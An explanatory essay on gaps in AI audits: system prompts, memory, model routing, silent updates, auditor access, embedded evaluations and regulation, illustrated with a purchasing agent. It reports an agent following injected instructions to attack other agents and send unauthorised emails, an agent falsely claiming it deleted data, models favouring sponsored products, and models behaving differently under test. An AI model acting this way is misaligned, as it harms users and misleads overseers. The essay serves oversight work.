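An auditor who tests a bare model does not see the system prompt a software company later adds. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models giving shopping advice. When system prompts served a company's commercial interests, most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A system prompt can also change suddenly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

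A deployer can also fine-tune the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

An agent's tools bring in text that the auditor never saw. In a case Cheong and colleagues take from Shapira and others, an agent followed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails. The purchasing agent also reads text written by outsiders, such as suppliers' catalogue pages. If supplier A adds a sentence to its page that makes the model more likely to choose supplier A, a test with the auditor's own catalogue will miss the effect.

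An agent's memory of past orders can strengthen its preference for one option. Suppose a new agent chooses A 52% of the time, and its chance of choosing A rises by half a point for every point that A's share of remembered orders is above 50%. In this invented example, A's share settles at 54%, because a remembered lead of four points adds two to the original 52%. An auditor who clears the memory between runs would measure 52%. A principal who asks the agent to forget its past orders can't be sure that it has. Shapira and others describe an agent that said it had deleted some names, but it had only removed them from a stored file, and they were still in the text of the current session.

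Long use by one person could affect an agent's advice in a similar way, as its stored history fills with that person's opinions. The evidence is indirect. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found that a past relationship could make an agent's public answers differ from its confidential ones, but they wrote that relationship into the prompt. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models followed instructions less reliably as conversations grew longer, so an instruction to treat suppliers equally might also weaken. A direct test would need copies of real users' accounts with the memories intact.

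Providers may also route requests between models, for example to a cheaper one when demand is high. If 70% of orders go to the audited model, which chooses A half the time, and 30% go to a model that chooses A 60% of the time, A gets 53% of all orders. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none reports in its responses which route a request took, so customers cannot tell how common routing is.

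Resellers are a further risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had relied on them. It audited three of these services and found that they often behaved differently from the official ones, with some showing signs that a different model was answering.

Even a customer who deals directly with the developer can get a new model under an old name. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. A careful customer could have followed those releases, but an update can also be *silent*, which Abraham and Bucknall define as the provider changing a system's behaviour without both disclosing the change and linking it to a named version and date. The change may be in the weights, a filter or a system prompt.

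Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months to look for undisclosed changes. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. If changes came at random at that rate, an audited endpoint would have a 42% chance of going a year without one. But the rate varied widely between providers, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. None appeared on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, although by the rule of three OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year per endpoint. A suspected change also may not affect any social tendency, since new chips or serving software can trigger the test.

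*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change". This much-cited example is weaker evidence of silent change than it seems because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the original study compared explicitly different versions.

An audit can be out of date on the day a model is released, because the developer may have changed the model after it was tested. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. This case concerned misuse for hacking, but a late fix could also change how a model treats people.

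Auditing the whole agent instead of the model alone would close some of these gaps, but it would also make the results noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

### Who can see what

No single party sees everything that shapes the agent's choices:

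| | Model's developer | Outside auditor with the weights | Auditor with only a public interface | Firm that buys the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training data and internal test results | Yes | If the developer shares them | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes |
| Version in service | Yes, on its own service | If the provider shows it | The provider's label | The provider's label |
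| System prompt, tools and memory | For its own products | If the deployer shares them | No | The parts it set up itself |
| Choices in real use | Its own traffic, where contracts allow | If someone shares them | No | Its own orders |

The manufacturer has the orders that would show a bias, but too few to detect one reliably, and it cannot explain what it finds. An auditor with the model's weights could investigate the cause but might not know how a customer has set up the agent.

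### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Black-box tests miss problems the auditor did not think to test for, and they cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

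With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a behaviour, instead of finding them by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see what it is still capable of. Casper and colleagues also describe *outside-the-box* access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. This helps an auditor decide what to test and trace a fault to its source. For example, an auditor who learned that all the raters came from one country would know which biases to look for.

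Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing whether a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to conservatives or liberals. Black-box tests can only collect examples. The researchers argue that there would be stronger evidence against tailoring if a classifier applied to the model's internal activity could not distinguish the two groups. This argument is sound, but the classifier will rarely fail, because even an even-handed model represents what users have said about their politics.

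Results since 2024 only partly support the argument. The best black-box tools in AuditBench beat the white-box ones, but access to training data or an earlier version of the model has helped in other trials.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor needs, because queries give evidence about the system itself, while documents describe what the developer meant to build. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Its main point still holds, and is more compatible with Casper and colleagues' position than the two titles suggest. Querying the deployed purchasing agent tests the effects of its system prompt, tools and routing, which the weights do not contain. An auditor who wants to know both what the agent does and why would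 need access to the deployed agent and the weights.

### Why developers limit access, and what they offer instead

Developers worry that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets, and people could misuse a leaked model. Some developers have also denied that auditors need deeper access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

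Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors access without handing over the model. An auditor could run white-box methods remotely through an interface that returns results but never the weights. Such an interface is difficult to design, because some results would let a clever user reconstruct the weights. The auditor could also develop the tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer could then run them on the real one. Or auditors could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, both long used in financial auditing, would cover the remaining risks. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

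Two companies have begun to give outside evaluators inside access. One is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

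The assessors have less access than an employee. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. However, thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and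 that Apollo Research may say how the gaps limit its conclusions.

Transluce's project comes closest to examining social tendencies. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could show that a test for manipulation is poor, but it would not measure how often a deployed assistant manipulates anyone. The announced plans also do not mention favouritism towards a supplier.

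Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's and chosen the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

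### Checking which model a provider serves

Even a thorough audit of a model's weights is of limited use to customers who cannot tell whether those weights produce the answers they receive. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine companies publish safety measurements, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model in service is the one measured. In its report on GPT-5, for example, OpenAI discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not say in the report which of these it tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, although some of its figures are the highest results from several internal versions.

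According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider might replace the advertised model with a smaller one from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. An auditor can check for this by comparing the provider's answers with those of the genuine model. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that such comparisons usually rely on one reference set-up, so an honest provider that edits its system prompt can appear to have substituted the model. A fine-tuned copy of the advertised model can also pass, because the advertised model is still its closest match, and this error is worse for someone worried about hidden bias.

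Chauvin and colleagues use a more sensitive signal to compare a service with its own past. Along with the next token, some services report the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the most likely candidate tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this many times. For each candidate, they average the log probability over an earlier and a later batch and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They then average these differences across candidates. To see whether the result could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the responses between the two batches and recalculate it.

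The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway returned. It also does not show what changed, so it can prompt a new audit but not replace one.

Stronger guarantees require the provider's help. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a *content hash*, a short code computed from its files, so that a customer can request the exact version an auditor tested. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that linking an audit to the version customers use is technically possible, though customers still have to trust the host to run those files. A cryptographic proof could remove the need for that trust by showing that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Chauvin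 and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, and a much faster alternative still depends on the provider's cooperation. Proving which weights ran would also not reveal what the agent had in its memory.

### What laws and pledges cover

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating social influence directly. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An assistant that pressed a distressed user into a ruinous investment could meet all of these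 conditions. Ordinary flattery usually would not, and a 52% lean towards one of two equally good suppliers almost certainly would not, because it involves no such technique and does not harm the buyer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. The risk covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, either on a large scale or aimed at people who make high-stakes decisions. This includes persuasion and personalised targeting, but hardly a small commercial preference. The code is voluntary, although signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Abraham and Bucknall say that EU rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. The Commission's numerical guide is based on computing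 power and applies mainly to fine-tuning, so a new system prompt could change an agent's behaviour without clearly requiring a new assessment. They propose requiring disclosure of any change to prompts, filters, routing or tools.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. It does not require anyone to test for social tendencies.

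In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, NPR reports. This monitoring could cover flattery or favouritism, but each company decides whether it does. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and those assessments concentrate on subversion and loss of control.

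### What a buyer can do without special access

The manufacturer can start by testing the agent on its own tasks, keeping its system prompt in place and swapping the suppliers' names in its catalogue. This covers much that an audit of the bare model leaves out, but it misses biases that nobody thought to test for and behaviour that changes when the agent recognises a test. The manufacturer should also read its contract, because six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study either restrict benchmarking or have broad clauses about competing products that could extend to it. Companies seem unlikely to enforce these terms against a firm checking its own purchases, but the risk is greater for an auditor who publishes comparisons.

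**Fixing the version** means requesting a model by its dated name instead of its general one. Five of the nine companies document how to do this. The filters around the model can still change, providers eventually retire old versions, and some finished products select the model automatically. A fixed version also keeps any bias it already has.

When the version changes, the manufacturer can **repeat its tests** before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends an automatic gate that blocks an update until it passes. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the same requests through both versions and measuring how often the outcomes differ. This works for outcomes that should be the same every time, such as whether the agent asks for approval. It doesn't work for the purchasing lean. If a version picks A in 52% of toss-ups, two runs of that same version will differ on 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 49.9%,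 of them. If an update raised A's share to 60%, the old and new versions would differ on 49.6%, slightly less than before. The manufacturer should instead compare A's total under each version. It can only run these checks on updates it knows about.

**Logging choices** gives the manufacturer evidence from real use. A useful log would record the quotes the agent saw, their order, the version label, the contents of the memory and the final choice. But with 200 toss-up orders a year, the manufacturer could reliably detect only a lean of about ten points or more. The log would also omit any quote the agent never retrieved. Cheong and colleagues also want providers to record when their own rules or incentives override a user's goal, but a customer cannot create those records alone.

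Limiting the agent's authority can remove a bias that nobody has detected. The agent could list every quote that meets the requirements, and an ordinary program could then choose at random among those that tie. A would win about half of the ties, whichever supplier the model favours. The agent would still judge which quotes qualify, so it could favour A by finding a small fault in B's delivery record. Requiring a manager's approval for large orders would limit the damage from one bad purchase, but the manager could miss the bias because each order would look correct on its own. Advice has no equivalent of the random draw, because the agent's wording can favour one side before anyone makes a choice.
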